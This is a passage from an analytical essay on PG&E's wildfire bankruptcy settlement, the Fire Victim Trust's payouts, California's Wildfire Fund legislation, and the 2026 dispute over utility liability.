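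The judge, Dennis Montali, could not approve a plan until he knew roughly how much PG&E owed. Trying tens of thousands of claims one by one would have taken decades, so bankruptcy law allows a court to estimate the total. A separate trial was to decide whether PG&E had caused the Tubbs Fire, the deadliest of the North Bay fires, although state investigators had cleared the company. Neither case reached a decision. In December 2019 PG&E agreed to pay the victims $13.5 billion through a new fund, the Fire Victim Trust, which made an estimate unnecessary. The parties negotiated that sum, and no court ever determined the victims' total losses.

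### Shareholders against bondholders

Two plans competed in the autumn of 2019. Large shareholders backed PG&E's own plan, which let them keep part of the company. A group of bondholders offered to put in new money in return for nearly all of the company, which would have left the old shareholders with almost nothing. The official committee representing fire victims supported the bondholders.

The committee's support was valuable because PG&E's shareholders needed the victims to vote for the plan. Under Chapter 11, shareholders normally cannot keep anything if a class of unsecured creditors is not paid in full and votes against the plan.

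The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving Reorganization Plan* (2020) records how PG&E's plan prevailed over the bondholders' plan. PG&E amended its plan on 13 December 2019, and the victims' committee switched its support to it. The bondholders settled on 22 January 2020. PG&E agreed to replace some of their bonds with new ones at lower interest and to leave others in force, and the bondholders dropped their plan, which left only PG&E's.

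Governor Newsom had rejected the plan on the day PG&E amended it, asking for a new board and stronger finances. ABI reported that his lawyer told the court he viewed the amount for victims as fair. Newsom gave his support in March 2020, after PG&E agreed to be put up for sale if the court had not confirmed a plan by 30 June and agreed not to raise customers' bills to pay for the fire claims.

### The regulator, the vote and the court

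The date was also PG&E's deadline for joining the Wildfire Fund. William Abrams, who took part in the CPUC's case as an individual, argued that the deadline applied to PG&E and not to the regulator, which should take as long as it needed. No other party agreed. The commissioners admitted that the schedule left no time to discuss every detail of the plan in depth. They described PG&E's recent safety performance as ranging "from dismal to abysmal" and found it odd that the company's testimony did not address its safety history. They still approved the plan on 28 May, but set conditions on PG&E's management and tightened oversight of the company.

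The victims had by then voted to accept the plan, which required the support of more than half of those voting, holding at least two-thirds of the value of the claims. Three members of the victims' committee had resigned in protest at tying compensation to PG&E's shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fire victims approve power giant's bankruptcy plan* (2020). Some victims alleged that a lawyer for the largest group of claimants had a conflict of interest, but Montali denied their motion to contest the vote.

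Other victims complained that ballots had arrived late or not at all, and asked for an independent examiner. The victims' committee investigated instead. It recounted the vote under harsh assumptions, such as counting every blank ballot as a no, and found that the plan still passed. Montali (2020), in *Memorandum Decision Regarding Motion to Appoint an Examiner*, accepted this finding and refused the request, though he regretted that some victims felt disenfranchised. The committee was not neutral, because it had negotiated the settlement, but it had also been objecting to parts of the plan that spring. The count was probably sound, and a better criticism of the vote is that the victims had no other plan to vote for.

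Montali approved the plan partly because rejecting it would have left tens of thousands of people where they had been for 17 months, with no other option in sight (Montali, 2020, *Memorandum Decision*). He also found that every creditor would get at least as much as in a liquidation. A mediator had just resolved the last big dispute with the victims, over how to value the Trust's shares and when it could sell them. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, had already dropped its claim to part of the $13.5 billion, according to RTO Insider's *PG&E Resolves Dispute with Fire Victims, FEMA*. Montali signed the order on 20 June, four days after PG&E pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the Camp Fire.

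### The $25.5 billion settlement

| Recipient | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Fire Victim Trust | $13.5 billion | $5.4 billion in cash at exit, $1.35 billion in cash in 2021 and 2022, and the rest in PG&E shares |
| Insurers and investors who had bought their claims | $11 billion | Cash |
| State and local governments | $1 billion | Cash |

Fire victims were the only claimants who had to take part of their payment in PG&E shares, ABI reported. The shares were supposed to be worth $6.75 billion, half of the victims' total payment.

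Insurers probably got cash because they had more bargaining power than the victims. They settled in September 2019, three months before the victims, when PG&E's shareholders badly needed allies against the bondholders. The insurers were also few, well funded and able to wait. In return for cash, they accepted $11 billion against $17 billion in early claims, or roughly 65 cents on the dollar. By the time the victims' committee settled, PG&E had already promised much of the cash it could hope to raise.

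Paying the victims in shares also protected the other shareholders. PG&E gave the Trust about 477 million shares, roughly 22 percent of the company. The shares were worth $4.31 billion, or $9.03 each, on the day PG&E left bankruptcy, according to accounts filed by the Fire Victim Trust (2023). To raise $6.75 billion in cash at that price, PG&E would have had to sell about 750 million shares, which would have diluted existing holdings much further. Because PG&E paid in shares instead, the victims began $2.4 billion short of the $6.75 billion.

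Through the Trust, people who had lost their homes in fires PG&E caused were now among its largest owners. Anything that lowered the share price, such as another fire, a heavy fine or a public takeover at a low price, also lowered their compensation. This gave survivors a financial reason to hope that the state would not punish PG&E, even if they wanted it punished.

### How the Trust sold its shares

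The Trust needed to sell its shares at an average of $14.13 each to reach $6.75 billion. The price was about $12 at the end of both 2020 and 2021, and the Trust sold nothing until January 2022. It then sold in large blocks over two years.

| Date | Shares | Price per share | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January and 14 April 2022 | 100 million | $12.06 (average) | $1.21 billion |
| 4 October 2022 | 35 million | $13.65 | $0.48 billion |
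| 27 October 2022 | 35 million | $14.77 | $0.52 billion |
| 12 December 2022 | 60 million | $15.14 | $0.91 billion |
| 9 January 2023 | 60 million | $15.26 | $0.92 billion |
| 11 April 2023 | 60 million | $16.11 | $0.97 billion |
| 12 July 2023 | 60 million | $17.56 | $1.05 billion |
| 13 December 2023 | 67.7 million | about $18 | $1.2 billion |
| Total | 477.7 million | about $15 | $7.2 billion |

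These figures combine the Trust's accounts with its securities filings, including filings that give the prices of individual sales (Fire Victim Trust, 2022; Fire Victim Trust, 2023). The average for the first 100 million shares comes from subtracting the later 2022 sales from the year's total.

The Trust gained by waiting to sell its shares, which brought in about $0.5 billion more than the settlement had promised and $2.9 billion more than they were worth at the start. It does not seem to have sold too early, since PG&E (2026) reported a market value for June 2025 that works out at about $14 a share. But waiting was a risky bet that few of the victims would have chosen. PG&E's equipment started another huge fire, the Dixie Fire, in July 2021, while the Trust still held every share.

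### What the victims received

By 30 September 2026 the Fire Victim Trust (2026) had finished deciding 254,776 claims from 71,787 people. It found 66,530 of those people eligible, awarded them $19.57 billion, and had paid them $13.72 billion by that date. On 14 October it made a last payment that brought each eligible victim to 71.25 percent of their award. The Trust had to pay all eligible victims the same percentage, so it started low and raised the percentage as it sold shares and learned how large the awards would be.

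Suppose a family had an approved claim of $500,000 and accepted it in the middle of 2021.

| Date | Percentage paid so far | New payment | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 30% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| February 2022 | 45% | $75,000 | $225,000 |
| January 2023 | 60% | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| April 2024 | 66% | $30,000 | $330,000 |
| October 2024 | 70% | $20,000 | $350,000 |
| October 2026 | 71.25% | $6,250 | $356,250 |

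The family never receives the other $143,750. If a lawyer takes a quarter of the payments, the family keeps about $267,000. Delay also lowers the value of the payments. At 5 percent interest, the full series was worth about $324,000 on the day PG&E left bankruptcy, or 65 percent of the claim, close to the share insurers got in cash. The Trust lobbied Congress to exempt the payments from income tax, and Congress did so in December 2024.

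The Trust could not pay victims in full because their awards came to $19.57 billion, 45 percent more than the $13.5 billion that PG&E promised. The shares, which were the main grievance in 2020, did not cause the shortfall. Including the October payment, the Trust will have distributed about $13.9 billion, slightly more than PG&E promised. Some of the extra came from lawsuits that the Trust had inherited from PG&E, such as one against former directors and officers that settled for $117 million, according to a Fire Victim Trust notice. An all-cash trust of the same size would have paid victims about the same percentage of their awards, though it could have paid them sooner.

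The 71.25 percent depends on how generous the awards were. In a lawsuit, PG&E would have argued each claim down. Once it had handed over a fixed sum, it had no reason to do so, because a larger award to one family only reduced the percentage for the others. A jury might have awarded less than $19.57 billion in total, or it might have awarded more, since juries can add punitive damages.

Cathy Yanni, the Trust's second trustee, said that victims had been wrong to expect full payment: "In bankruptcy, no one gets 100%." That is usually true of unsecured creditors in an insolvent company, but PG&E's suppliers, who were unsecured creditors like the victims, did get 100 percent. Montali's decision lists PG&E's general unsecured creditors among the classes that the plan left unimpaired, meaning they kept all their rights to payment.

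### Delays and administrative costs

In the spring of 2021, nine months after PG&E left bankruptcy, the Trust had paid $141.3 million to 7,547 people, just over a tenth of the victims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Payments To PG&E Wildfire Victims Up To $141M, But Process Moving Slow*. Preliminary payments, which the Trust capped at $25,000, made up about two-thirds of that amount. Fewer than 200 people had received a percentage of an approved claim.

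Claims were difficult to process partly because the losses were so varied. A typical claimant made three or four separate claims, for a house, its contents, lost income, emotional distress, injury or a death in the family, and the Trust had to value each one. It had reached decisions on 36 percent of victims' submitted questionnaires at the start of 2022 and 91 percent by the end of that year.

Survivors resented the Trust's overheads. A KQED review carried by Claims Journal (2021) identified more than half a dozen law firms and financial institutions profiting from the Trust. One survivor, whose rent was three times his old mortgage in Paradise, complained that there was "not much to show for it". The Trust's operating expenses were $93.3 million in 2021 and $96.4 million in 2022, according to its accounts. Most of this went to BrownGreer, the firm that processed the claims. In 2021 it assigned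 568 people, who worked just over 500,000 hours at an average of $123 an hour.

Yanni (2023), in *Letter from the Trustee*, put the Trust's overheads for 2022 at about 0.65 percent of the fund. That implies a fund of nearly $15 billion, which must include money the Trust had already paid out. The Trust's net assets fell from $10.1 billion to $7.7 billion during 2022, so overheads were closer to 1.1 percent of what it held. It is more useful to compare overheads with approved claims. The Trust spent 5.5 cents for each dollar of claims it approved in 2021 and 2.2 cents in 2022, which is modest for such complicated work and far less than a lawyer's usual share. The survivors' complaint was fair when they made it, because the Trust had to hire staff before it could pay many claims, but the slow start harmed them much more than the overheads did.

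### The cost to shareholders, lenders and ratepayers

PG&E had about 530 million shares before it left bankruptcy and roughly 2.1 billion afterwards, so existing shareholders who bought no new shares saw their combined stake fall from the whole company to about a quarter of it. Their shares were worth about $4.8 billion at the exit price, slightly more than the $4.2 billion at which the stock market had valued them two weeks before the filing. These shareholders had suffered their losses before the bankruptcy, and the case itself cost them little or nothing.

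| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Fire victims | 71.25% of $19.57 billion in awards, over more than five years |
| Insurers and buyers of their claims | $11 billion in cash, about 65% of early claims |
| Bondholders | Old bonds left in force, repaid or exchanged for new ones |
| Suppliers and other general creditors | Full payment |
| Old shareholders | About a quarter of the company, worth $4.8 billion at exit |
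| Ratepayers | No direct charge for the fire claims, but a utility with much more debt |

The old shareholders kept $4.8 billion, a little less than the $5.6 billion of awards that the Trust will never pay. If claims had been paid strictly in order of rank, that $4.8 billion would have gone to the victims before the shareholders. The victims gave it up by voting for the plan, without knowing how far their claims would exceed the settlement.

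PG&E paid for the plan with $9 billion of new shares and more than $13 billion of borrowing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E emerges from bankruptcy*. Its debt rose from about $22 billion to $38 billion, just as it needed an estimated $40 billion to make its network safer.

State law required the plan to be "neutral, on average" for ratepayers, and the CPUC found that it was. PG&E expected to save customers $1.4 billion in interest by replacing old bonds with cheaper ones, and it would charge them about $154 million in fees for doing so. It agreed not to charge them for its bankruptcy lawyers and advisers. But several parties had warned that so much debt could make future borrowing more expensive, which would raise bills. The CPUC left this risk out of the neutrality test and treated it as a question about PG&E's financial condition, because PG&E would have had to raise the money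 for victims whether or not it went bankrupt. That is true, but the finding of neutrality therefore did not cover the most likely way for the disaster to raise customers' bills.

PG&E also planned to refinance $7.5 billion of the fire costs with bonds that customers would repay through a charge on their bills. Such bonds carry low interest because repayment is secure. PG&E would offset the charge with an equal credit, paid from a reserve. It would add to the reserve with the tax it saved by setting its losses against later profits. TURN, a consumer group, pointed out that the arrangement would make customers responsible for a cost that otherwise fell only on PG&E and its shareholders. Customers pay nothing extra if everything goes as planned, but the credits may not cover the charge if PG&E's profits and tax savings come too late or fall short. The CPUC approved the bonds in a separate case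 in 2021.

### Whether a faster exit paid victims sooner

Defenders of the settlement usually say that victims needed money quickly. "We are going to start getting money into the hands of the victims," said Robert Julian, a lawyer for their committee, in KQED's *Judge to OK $58B Plan to End PG&E Bankruptcy After Wildfires*. The CPUC said it had kept to the June deadline for the same reason, since victims could receive nothing until PG&E left bankruptcy.

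Victims received little money in the first year after PG&E left bankruptcy. The Fire Victim Trust received $5.4 billion in cash on 1 July 2020. By 30 June 2021 it had distributed about $436 million, according to its *Interim Financial Announcement* (2021). That is 3 percent of the total it will eventually pay. Payments were slow because the Trust had not reviewed the claims. If the court had arranged for someone to start valuing claims during the 17 months of bankruptcy, victims could have received large payments in the summer of 2020, or could have waited for a later exit without being paid any later.

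Nobody arranged that, so a later exit would probably have delayed every payment by about as long. At 5 percent interest, waiting another year would have cost the family with the $500,000 claim about $15,000. A settlement 5 percent larger would have made up for the delay. It would have given the victims about $0.7 billion more in total, a small sum beside the $4.8 billion that the old shareholders kept. This estimate understates the harm to people in trailers or rented rooms, for whom a year mattered far more than 5 percent.

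Holding out could also have reduced the victims' settlement. Without access to the Wildfire Fund, PG&E would have been worth less and paid more to borrow, and another fire could have added to its debts. By June 2020 there was no rival plan, and Montali was very probably right that rejecting PG&E's would have hurt the victims.

The defence is much weaker for December 2019, when the bondholders still had a competing plan, the estimation case was running, and the shareholders could not keep their stake without the victims' votes. Six months before the deadline, the committee dropped its support for the rival plan in exchange for $13.5 billion, half of it in shares. It could have asked for more shares if the share price fell, or for a further payment if the awards exceeded the settlement. Either term would have put some of the risk on the shareholders, who had the most to gain from a quick deal.

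## California's Wildfire Fund and the repeated bargaining over it

PG&E's bankruptcy settled the claims from its fires up to 2018, but one more large fire could have made the company insolvent again. Edison and SDG&E faced a similar risk, because inverse condemnation makes utilities pay for burned property even if they were not careless. AB 1054 set up the Wildfire Fund to pay claims from later fires. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, credit-rating agencies had warned that they would probably downgrade the utilities further unless the state took meaningful action by 12 July 2019. Governor Newsom signed the law that day. The legislature provided up to $18 billion more in 2025, and in 2026 it refused to limit what utilities owe.

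### Who pays into the fund

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) offered the utilities two versions of the fund. Under the first, a utility could borrow money for fire claims. The CPUC would then decide how much of the cost the utility could charge its customers, and the utility had to repay the fund in full within six months of that decision. The second version was more like insurance. Shareholders had to pay into the fund in advance, but a utility would repay only the costs that the CPUC attributed to the utility's imprudence, up to a cap. Edison and SDG&E, the two large utilities that were not bankrupt, committed to the second version within the 15 days allowed. PG&E joined when it left bankruptcy.

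Shareholders of the three companies pay $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year for ten years. The law divides these payments among the companies mainly by how much land and how many miles of line each has in areas of high fire risk.

| | Share | First payment | Each year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 64.2% | $4.8 billion | $193 million | $6.7 billion |
| Edison | 31.5% | $2.4 billion | $95 million | $3.3 billion |
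| SDG&E | 4.3% | $0.3 billion | $13 million | $0.5 billion |
| All three | 100% | $7.5 billion | $300 million | $10.5 billion |

The companies are not allowed to add these contributions to bills. Customers pay another $10.5 billion through a charge of about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $2.50 a month for a household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours. They were already paying this charge for electricity the state bought during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. AB 1054 extended the charge, which would otherwise have ended after 2021, so the law prevented a price cut rather than raising prices.

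The two halves total $21 billion, but the fund will collect much of that over many years. The state lent it cash to start with, and the customers' charge repays the loan.

In the law's opening findings, the legislature reasoned that utilities need capital to make their networks safer and that customers benefit when that capital is cheap. It also described, without naming PG&E, a "major electrical corporation" that was on criminal probation and in bankruptcy. Lawmakers said they wanted to protect utilities that were "safe actors". In exchange, they required the three companies to invest $5 billion in safety without earning a return for shareholders, which would save customers roughly $2.5 billion over 20 years.

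### Prudence reviews after AB 1054

The fund pays claims before anyone decides whether the utility was careful, which solves the cash problem that drove PG&E into bankruptcy. The utility settles with the people it harmed and covers the first $1 billion of claims in a year, or more if its required insurance is larger. It then sends the remaining claims to the fund's administrator, the California Earthquake Authority, which checks that the settlements are reasonable and provides the money. Once the utility has settled nearly all the claims, it applies to the CPUC for a prudence review.

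AB 1054 made that review easier for utilities to pass. After the 2007 fires, SDG&E had to prove that it had acted reasonably. Under the new law, the CPUC presumes that a utility acted reasonably if it held a valid safety certificate when the fire started. A consumer group or another party can overturn the presumption by raising "serious doubt" about the utility's conduct, and the utility must then prove that it acted reasonably.

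To get a certificate, a utility must, among other things, have a safety committee on its board, act on the latest assessment of its safety culture and design executive pay to promote safety. These conditions mostly concern how the company is organised, so a utility can hold a certificate and still neglect a particular power line.

The presumption probably helps a utility more when records are incomplete or experts disagree about what caused a failure than when the evidence is clear. A consumer group could have raised serious doubt about SDG&E's conduct with the untrimmed sycamore alone, and the company would again have had to prove that it acted reasonably. Under AB 1054, the CPUC can also allow part of a utility's costs if heat, wind or dry air made the fire worse.

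The law gives the CPUC 12 months to propose a decision, with a possible six-month extension, whereas SDG&E had waited ten years. But the 12 months begin only when the utility applies. PG&E applied on 14 November 2025 for a review of the 2019 Kincade Fire and the 2021 Dixie Fire, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), the public body that oversees the fund. The CPUC scheduled its proposed decision for 13 November 2026, more than five years after the Dixie Fire. Seven years after AB 1054 passed, utilities and consumer groups still had little guidance on how much doubt counts as serious.

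Those two fires put little strain on the fund. PG&E estimated claims of $1.325 billion for Kincade and $2.15 billion for Dixie, and the fund covers only the part above $1 billion. For Kincade it pays at most 40 percent of an allowed claim, because that fire started while PG&E was bankrupt.

### The cap and a $10 billion fire

If the CPUC finds that a utility was imprudent, the utility has to pay the fund back, but only up to a cap:

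cap = 20% of shareholders' investment in the utility's wires − repayments for its other recent fires

The Senate committee put the 2016 to 2018 average of this 20 percent at about $2.1 billion for PG&E, $2.2 billion for Edison and $692 million for SDG&E. The amount rises as a company invests in its network.

Suppose shareholders have $20 billion invested in a utility's wires, which makes the cap $4 billion. The utility's equipment starts a fire that causes $10 billion of damage. Insurance covers the first $1 billion and the fund pays the other $9 billion.

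| Finding | The utility repays | The fund bears |
|---|---|---|
| The utility was prudent | Nothing | $9 billion |
| A third of the fund's payment was due to imprudence | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| The utility was imprudent throughout | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| The utility was imprudent throughout and has lost its cap | $9 billion | Nothing |

Before AB 1054, an imprudent utility would have had to pay the whole $9 billion. Now the fund pays $5 billion of it, even though the CPUC has blamed the company for the loss. Customers supply half of the fund's planned money, so over the fund's life they pay about $2.5 billion of the loss.

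A utility loses the cap if the administrator finds that it showed "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others". According to the California Wildfire Fund's *Participating Utility Companies*, it also loses the cap if it had no valid safety certificate on the day the fire started. Under the statute, the cap applies only while the fund exists, so it lapses if the administrator closes the fund because the money has run out.

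The cap weakens the utility's incentive to prevent very large fires. In the example, an imprudent utility repays $4 billion whether the damage is $5 billion or $30 billion. A second imprudent fire soon afterwards might cost it nothing more, because the cap covers repayments over three years. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that the cap, rather than the company's worth, limits what the utility can lose. For a utility worth $20 billion, reducing the chance of an imprudent $30 billion fire by one percentage point saves an expected $0.2 billion without the cap, but only $0.04 billion with it.

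That comparison leaves out some of what a utility stands to lose. Its share price would fall after a fire, and it would risk losing the cap if its managers knowingly skipped a precaution. But the administrator can remove the cap only after finding something worse than carelessness, and most neglected maintenance probably doesn't meet that standard.

### The Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire started near Edison's equipment on 7 January 2025 and burned through the Los Angeles suburb of Altadena, killing 19 people and destroying about 9,400 buildings. In August 2026 fire officials said that Edison's equipment had sparked it, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). In October a judge ruled that Edison must face a jury trial over a central claim in the victims' lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's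 Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026).

The fund's administrators wrote in a draft report in July 2025 that claims from the Eaton fire might be large enough to "fully exhaust" the fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Eaton fire could bankrupt California's $21 billion wildfire fund* (2025). State senator Ben Allen later spoke of tens of billions of dollars in liabilities, as reported in The Answer San Diego's *California lawmakers discuss increasing costs of multi-billion dollar wildfire fund*.

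On 31 March 2026 the fund held $14.4 billion, up $1.2 billion in a year. It expected to pay PG&E another $273 million, mostly for the Dixie Fire, leaving about $14.1 billion. A fire that cost Edison more than about $15.1 billion, including the $1 billion the fund would not cover, would therefore have emptied the fund. In the first quarter of 2026 the fund added only $213 million from customers and $103 million from investment earnings.

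The final cost depends partly on how hard Edison bargains with insurers. By May it had reportedly settled two insurers' claims for an average of 55 cents on the dollar. Under AB 1054, the administrator approves settlements of 40 cents or less almost automatically, but must be satisfied that a higher one is justified. For every $10 billion insurers paid to policyholders, settling at 55 cents instead of 40 costs the fund another $1.5 billion. Edison has little financial reason to resist higher settlements if it expects to hit the cap anyway or to pass its prudence review.

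Edison also set up its own programme to pay victims without a lawsuit. By 21 April 2026 it had offered $475 million but paid only $95 million, to 735 claimants. Its offers had passed $750 million by July, according to Claims Journal's *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). The fund agreed to advance Edison money to settle more claims early.

PG&E's shareholders and customers are helping to pay for this fire. The shareholders contribute about twice as much to the fund as Edison's do, but PG&E's own fires have used relatively little of it. Japan's other nuclear operators are similarly helping to pay for TEPCO's disaster, although the California companies joined their fund before the fire.

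### SB 254

In September 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 254, which closed the original fund to fires that started after 19 September 2025 and created a new account of up to $18 billion for them. Customers and utility shareholders will each pay half. Lawmakers acted before they knew whether the Eaton Fire would qualify for money from the original fund, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2025).

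Separating the two pools keeps the Eaton claims from consuming the money for the next fire, but the original fund could run out before Edison has paid all those claims. In that case, SB 254 lets Edison raise the missing money through bonds that its customers repay, according to the California Legislature's *SB 254* analysis. If the CPUC later decides that Edison was imprudent, Edison must credit customers for the disallowed costs, with interest.

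A smaller change to the cap helps utilities. AB 1054 based the cap on shareholders' investment in the year the CPUC disallowed the costs. Under the current text in Legalfina's *Section § 3291*, the calculation uses the year the fire started, once all the large utilities have joined the new account. This lowers the cap for a growing company, which had less invested in the earlier year. If shareholders' investment grows by 8 percent a year and the CPUC decides five years after the fire, the cap is about a third lower than under the old rule.

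Even $18 billion may not last. SB 254 required the California Earthquake Authority to study the whole system, and in April 2026 the authority reported that the fund would need about $36 billion to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026). The study also set out ways to reduce that cost or shift it elsewhere, including changes to utilities' liability and a state-run liability insurance programme.

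### The dispute of 2026

Governor Newsom took up wildfire liability in August 2026, in the last weeks of his final legislative session. He wanted to stop insurers from recovering their wildfire costs from utilities and to pay victims faster (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026, *Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires*). He also wanted to limit some of the damages that victims could claim.

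The ban on insurers' claims could have saved utilities a lot of money. In PG&E's bankruptcy, insurers and investors who had bought their claims received $11 billion of the $25.5 billion settlement. Insurers said they would have to raise premiums, in a state where home insurance was already expensive and hard to find. Fire survivors protested outside the governor's mansion.

Lawmakers rejected the plan. In the last week of August, Newsom and the leaders of both houses agreed on a much weaker bill, SB 492. *California Lawmakers Adjourn Without Voting on Wildfire Bill* (Claims Journal, 2026) and *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session* (Sumagaysay, 2026) describe how the bill differed from the plan.

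| | The governor's plan | SB 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' claims against utilities | Banned | Allowed, but insurers could not sell them to investors |
| Victims' damages | Stricter rules for some emotional and other non-economic harm, and caps on some claims | No new limits |
| Lawyers' fees | Limits | Caps in insurers' cases, none on contingency fees in individuals' lawsuits |
| Executives' bonuses | Banned after certain fires | Banned after fires that damage or destroy more than 500 buildings |

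SB 492 would also have created a faster way to pay victims and strengthened the Wildfire Fund. Investors had hoped for much more. On Monday 31 August, PG&E's shares fell by 20 percent and Edison's by 23 percent. That day, the chief executives of the two companies wrote to legislative leaders that the state's utilities had lost $20 billion of market value since the previous Thursday, and warned of less investment and "cascading impacts" on the economy and on California's climate goals.

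The Assembly ended its session on Tuesday without voting on the bill. Its speaker, Robert Rivas, said the proposal did not deliver enough relief or reform and that lawmakers would return to the subject in the autumn. Monique Limón, the state Senate leader, was disappointed, according to *California lawmakers stall Newsom's wildfire liability bill* (Austin, 2026). Jamie Court, president of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, accused lawmakers of reneging on a deal because the utilities disliked it.

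PG&E's shares rose by 6 percent that day and Edison's by 8.9 percent, though both remained about 15 percent below the previous Friday's level. Investors apparently preferred no law to SB 492, although the bill would have strengthened the fund. They may have thought that passing a weak compromise would end the discussion before a better bill could be negotiated.

The next morning, PG&E (2026) announced a strategic review and deferred about $2 billion of investment. Fitch, a credit-rating agency, responded to the dispute by cutting its outlook, a warning that a downgrade may follow.

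Newsom told reporters that he would be "here until January" and did not rule out calling lawmakers back for a special session. At the end of October, a special session was still only speculation, according to *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot* (Walters, 2026). Walters also thought Newsom might seek a deal with the new legislature in December, his last full month in office.

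### How investment gives a utility bargaining power

A utility could hardly threaten to cut off California's electricity, because it has a legal duty to serve its customers and the threat would strengthen the case for a public takeover. But a power network needs new money every year, and investors can refuse to supply it or charge more for it. If passing a law, or failing to pass one, makes investors nervous, the public pays part of the cost even if the power stays on.

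The process starts with a fall in the share price. A utility that needs $1 billion for an investment has to sell 50 million shares at $20 each, but 62.5 million if the price falls 20 percent to $16. The extra shares leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, so managers who work for them have a reason to put off the investment. Lenders may also ask for more interest. The CPUC sets prices that cover a utility's reasonable cost of capital, so customers eventually pay much of any increase in that cost.

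PG&E left bankruptcy needing an estimated $40 billion to make its network safer. An extra percentage point on the cost of that capital would add $400 million a year to bills at first, or $25 for each of the 16 million people PG&E serves. The company would not have to threaten anyone for this to happen. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that markets punish unwelcome reforms automatically, and that governments learn to avoid the punishment.

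California's legislature had estimates of this cost in 2019. Its budget adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office, calculated how much more the three utilities' customers would pay if credit ratings fell from A, a strong rating:

| | Fall to BBB | Fall to BB (junk) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in electricity prices | 1–4% | 4–11% |
| Typical household, each month | $1–4 | $3–12 |
| All customers, over ten years | $5–11 billion | $17–35 billion |

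Edison's rating was then BBB-, the lowest grade above junk. The gap between the two columns suggests that a downgrade to junk would have cost customers roughly $12 billion to $24 billion more over ten years, which exceeds the $10.5 billion that AB 1054 required from them. The law was probably a good bargain for customers if it kept the utilities' ratings above junk, although a different law might have done so for less.

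### Two views of the utilities' warnings

The utilities say they were describing a real cost. The estimates from 2019 support them, and so do some public bodies with no stake in their profits. Serizawa (2025), who directs the state office that represents ratepayers before the CPUC, supported continuing the fund but wanted the state to re-examine inverse condemnation and consider reasonable limits on claims. The CPUC has recommended exploring caps on utilities' liability, according to RCRC's *After Deadly Wildfires, California Utility Regulator Suggests Exploring Avenues*. A lobbyist for utility workers' unions similarly complained that workers and ratepayers had lost out while lawyers and insurers won.

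Consumer Watchdog called the companies' campaign "bailout blackmail". On this view, the utilities used the prospect of lower investment to make the public pay for fires the companies had caused. The governor's plan would have moved costs onto other people. Insurers would have had to recover from policyholders what they could not recover from a utility, and victims with capped claims would have had to bear the rest of their losses themselves.

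The $20 billion figure is weak evidence for the utilities' case. A share price falls when news is worse than investors expected, and many had expected the legislature to help. "The market had false expectations," said John Harabedian, an Assembly member from Pasadena. Part of the $20 billion was therefore a gain that shareholders had expected but never received. Customers did not lose anything close to $20 billion, although the lower share price did make new capital more expensive than it had been a week earlier.

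Moving the cost of wildfires from utilities to insurers might reduce it, because insurers hold many kinds of risk in many places and may charge less to carry wildfire risk than a utility's investors do. Investors who fear a fire want a higher return on everything they put into the company, including equipment that could never start one. This is the best argument for the governor's plan. But a utility can trim trees, replace old hooks and switch off lines in high winds, and a home insurer cannot. Taking liability away from the utility would weaken its reason to do these things. AB 1054 had already removed some of that liability by capping repayments, and a ban on insurers' claims would have removed more.

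Both views are partly right about the utilities' conduct. The companies could be right that their capital costs would rise and still exaggerate the increase, and they had a strong incentive to exaggerate when a favourable law might pass. A company can also make its own warning come true by deferring projects it could afford. PG&E's deferral would be easier to judge if the company showed which projects it had stopped and how much more it would have paid to finance them.

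### The limits of this power

Lawmakers refused the governor's plan despite the fall in share prices, which shows that the utilities' power has limits. One reason is that refusing adds a few dollars to millions of bills only slowly, and experts can dispute how much of the increase the refusal caused. Those who would have lost from the plan were more visible. Survivors came to Sacramento to oppose it, and insurers could warn of higher prices just as the utilities did. Lawmakers also had only a few weeks to consider a complicated proposal.

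The utilities had more bargaining power in 2019 than in 2026. In 2019 PG&E was bankrupt, Edison was one step from a junk credit rating, and the rating agencies had set a deadline for the state to act. By 2026 the legislature had already promised $18 billion for future fires. That made another bankruptcy less likely and refusing more help less risky, so the promise may have weakened the utilities' case.

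The refusal was incomplete, however. The compromise that the utilities opposed also failed, though their opposition may not have been decisive, since Harabedian and others thought the bill did too little for survivors. The speaker promised to try again, so the companies lost only time. If the legislature steps in after every large fire or sharp fall in share prices, investors will expect it to do so again, which is how a soft budget constraint develops.

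Deferring investment also costs the utility money. The CPUC allows the utilities' shareholders a return of just under 10 percent, according to a working draft by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. If shareholders would have supplied half of the $2 billion that PG&E deferred, they give up nearly $100 million a year in profit for as long as the company waits. Customers avoid about $150 million a year in financing costs, at the average rate of 7.5 percent for all capital, but they go without whatever the $2 billion would have built. AB 1054 also limits which projects PG&E can safely defer, because it requires the company to maintain its lines to minimise the risk of catastrophic fires.

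## Criminal cases and penalties against the companies and their executives

A government that cannot close a utility can still fine it, supervise it, prosecute its managers or threaten its licence. Courts in California have convicted PG&E of 91 felonies, but prosecutors charged none of its executives over the Camp Fire. Japan's penal code punishes people rather than companies, so the only criminal case over Fukushima was against three TEPCO executives, none of whom was convicted.

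### The San Bruno convictions

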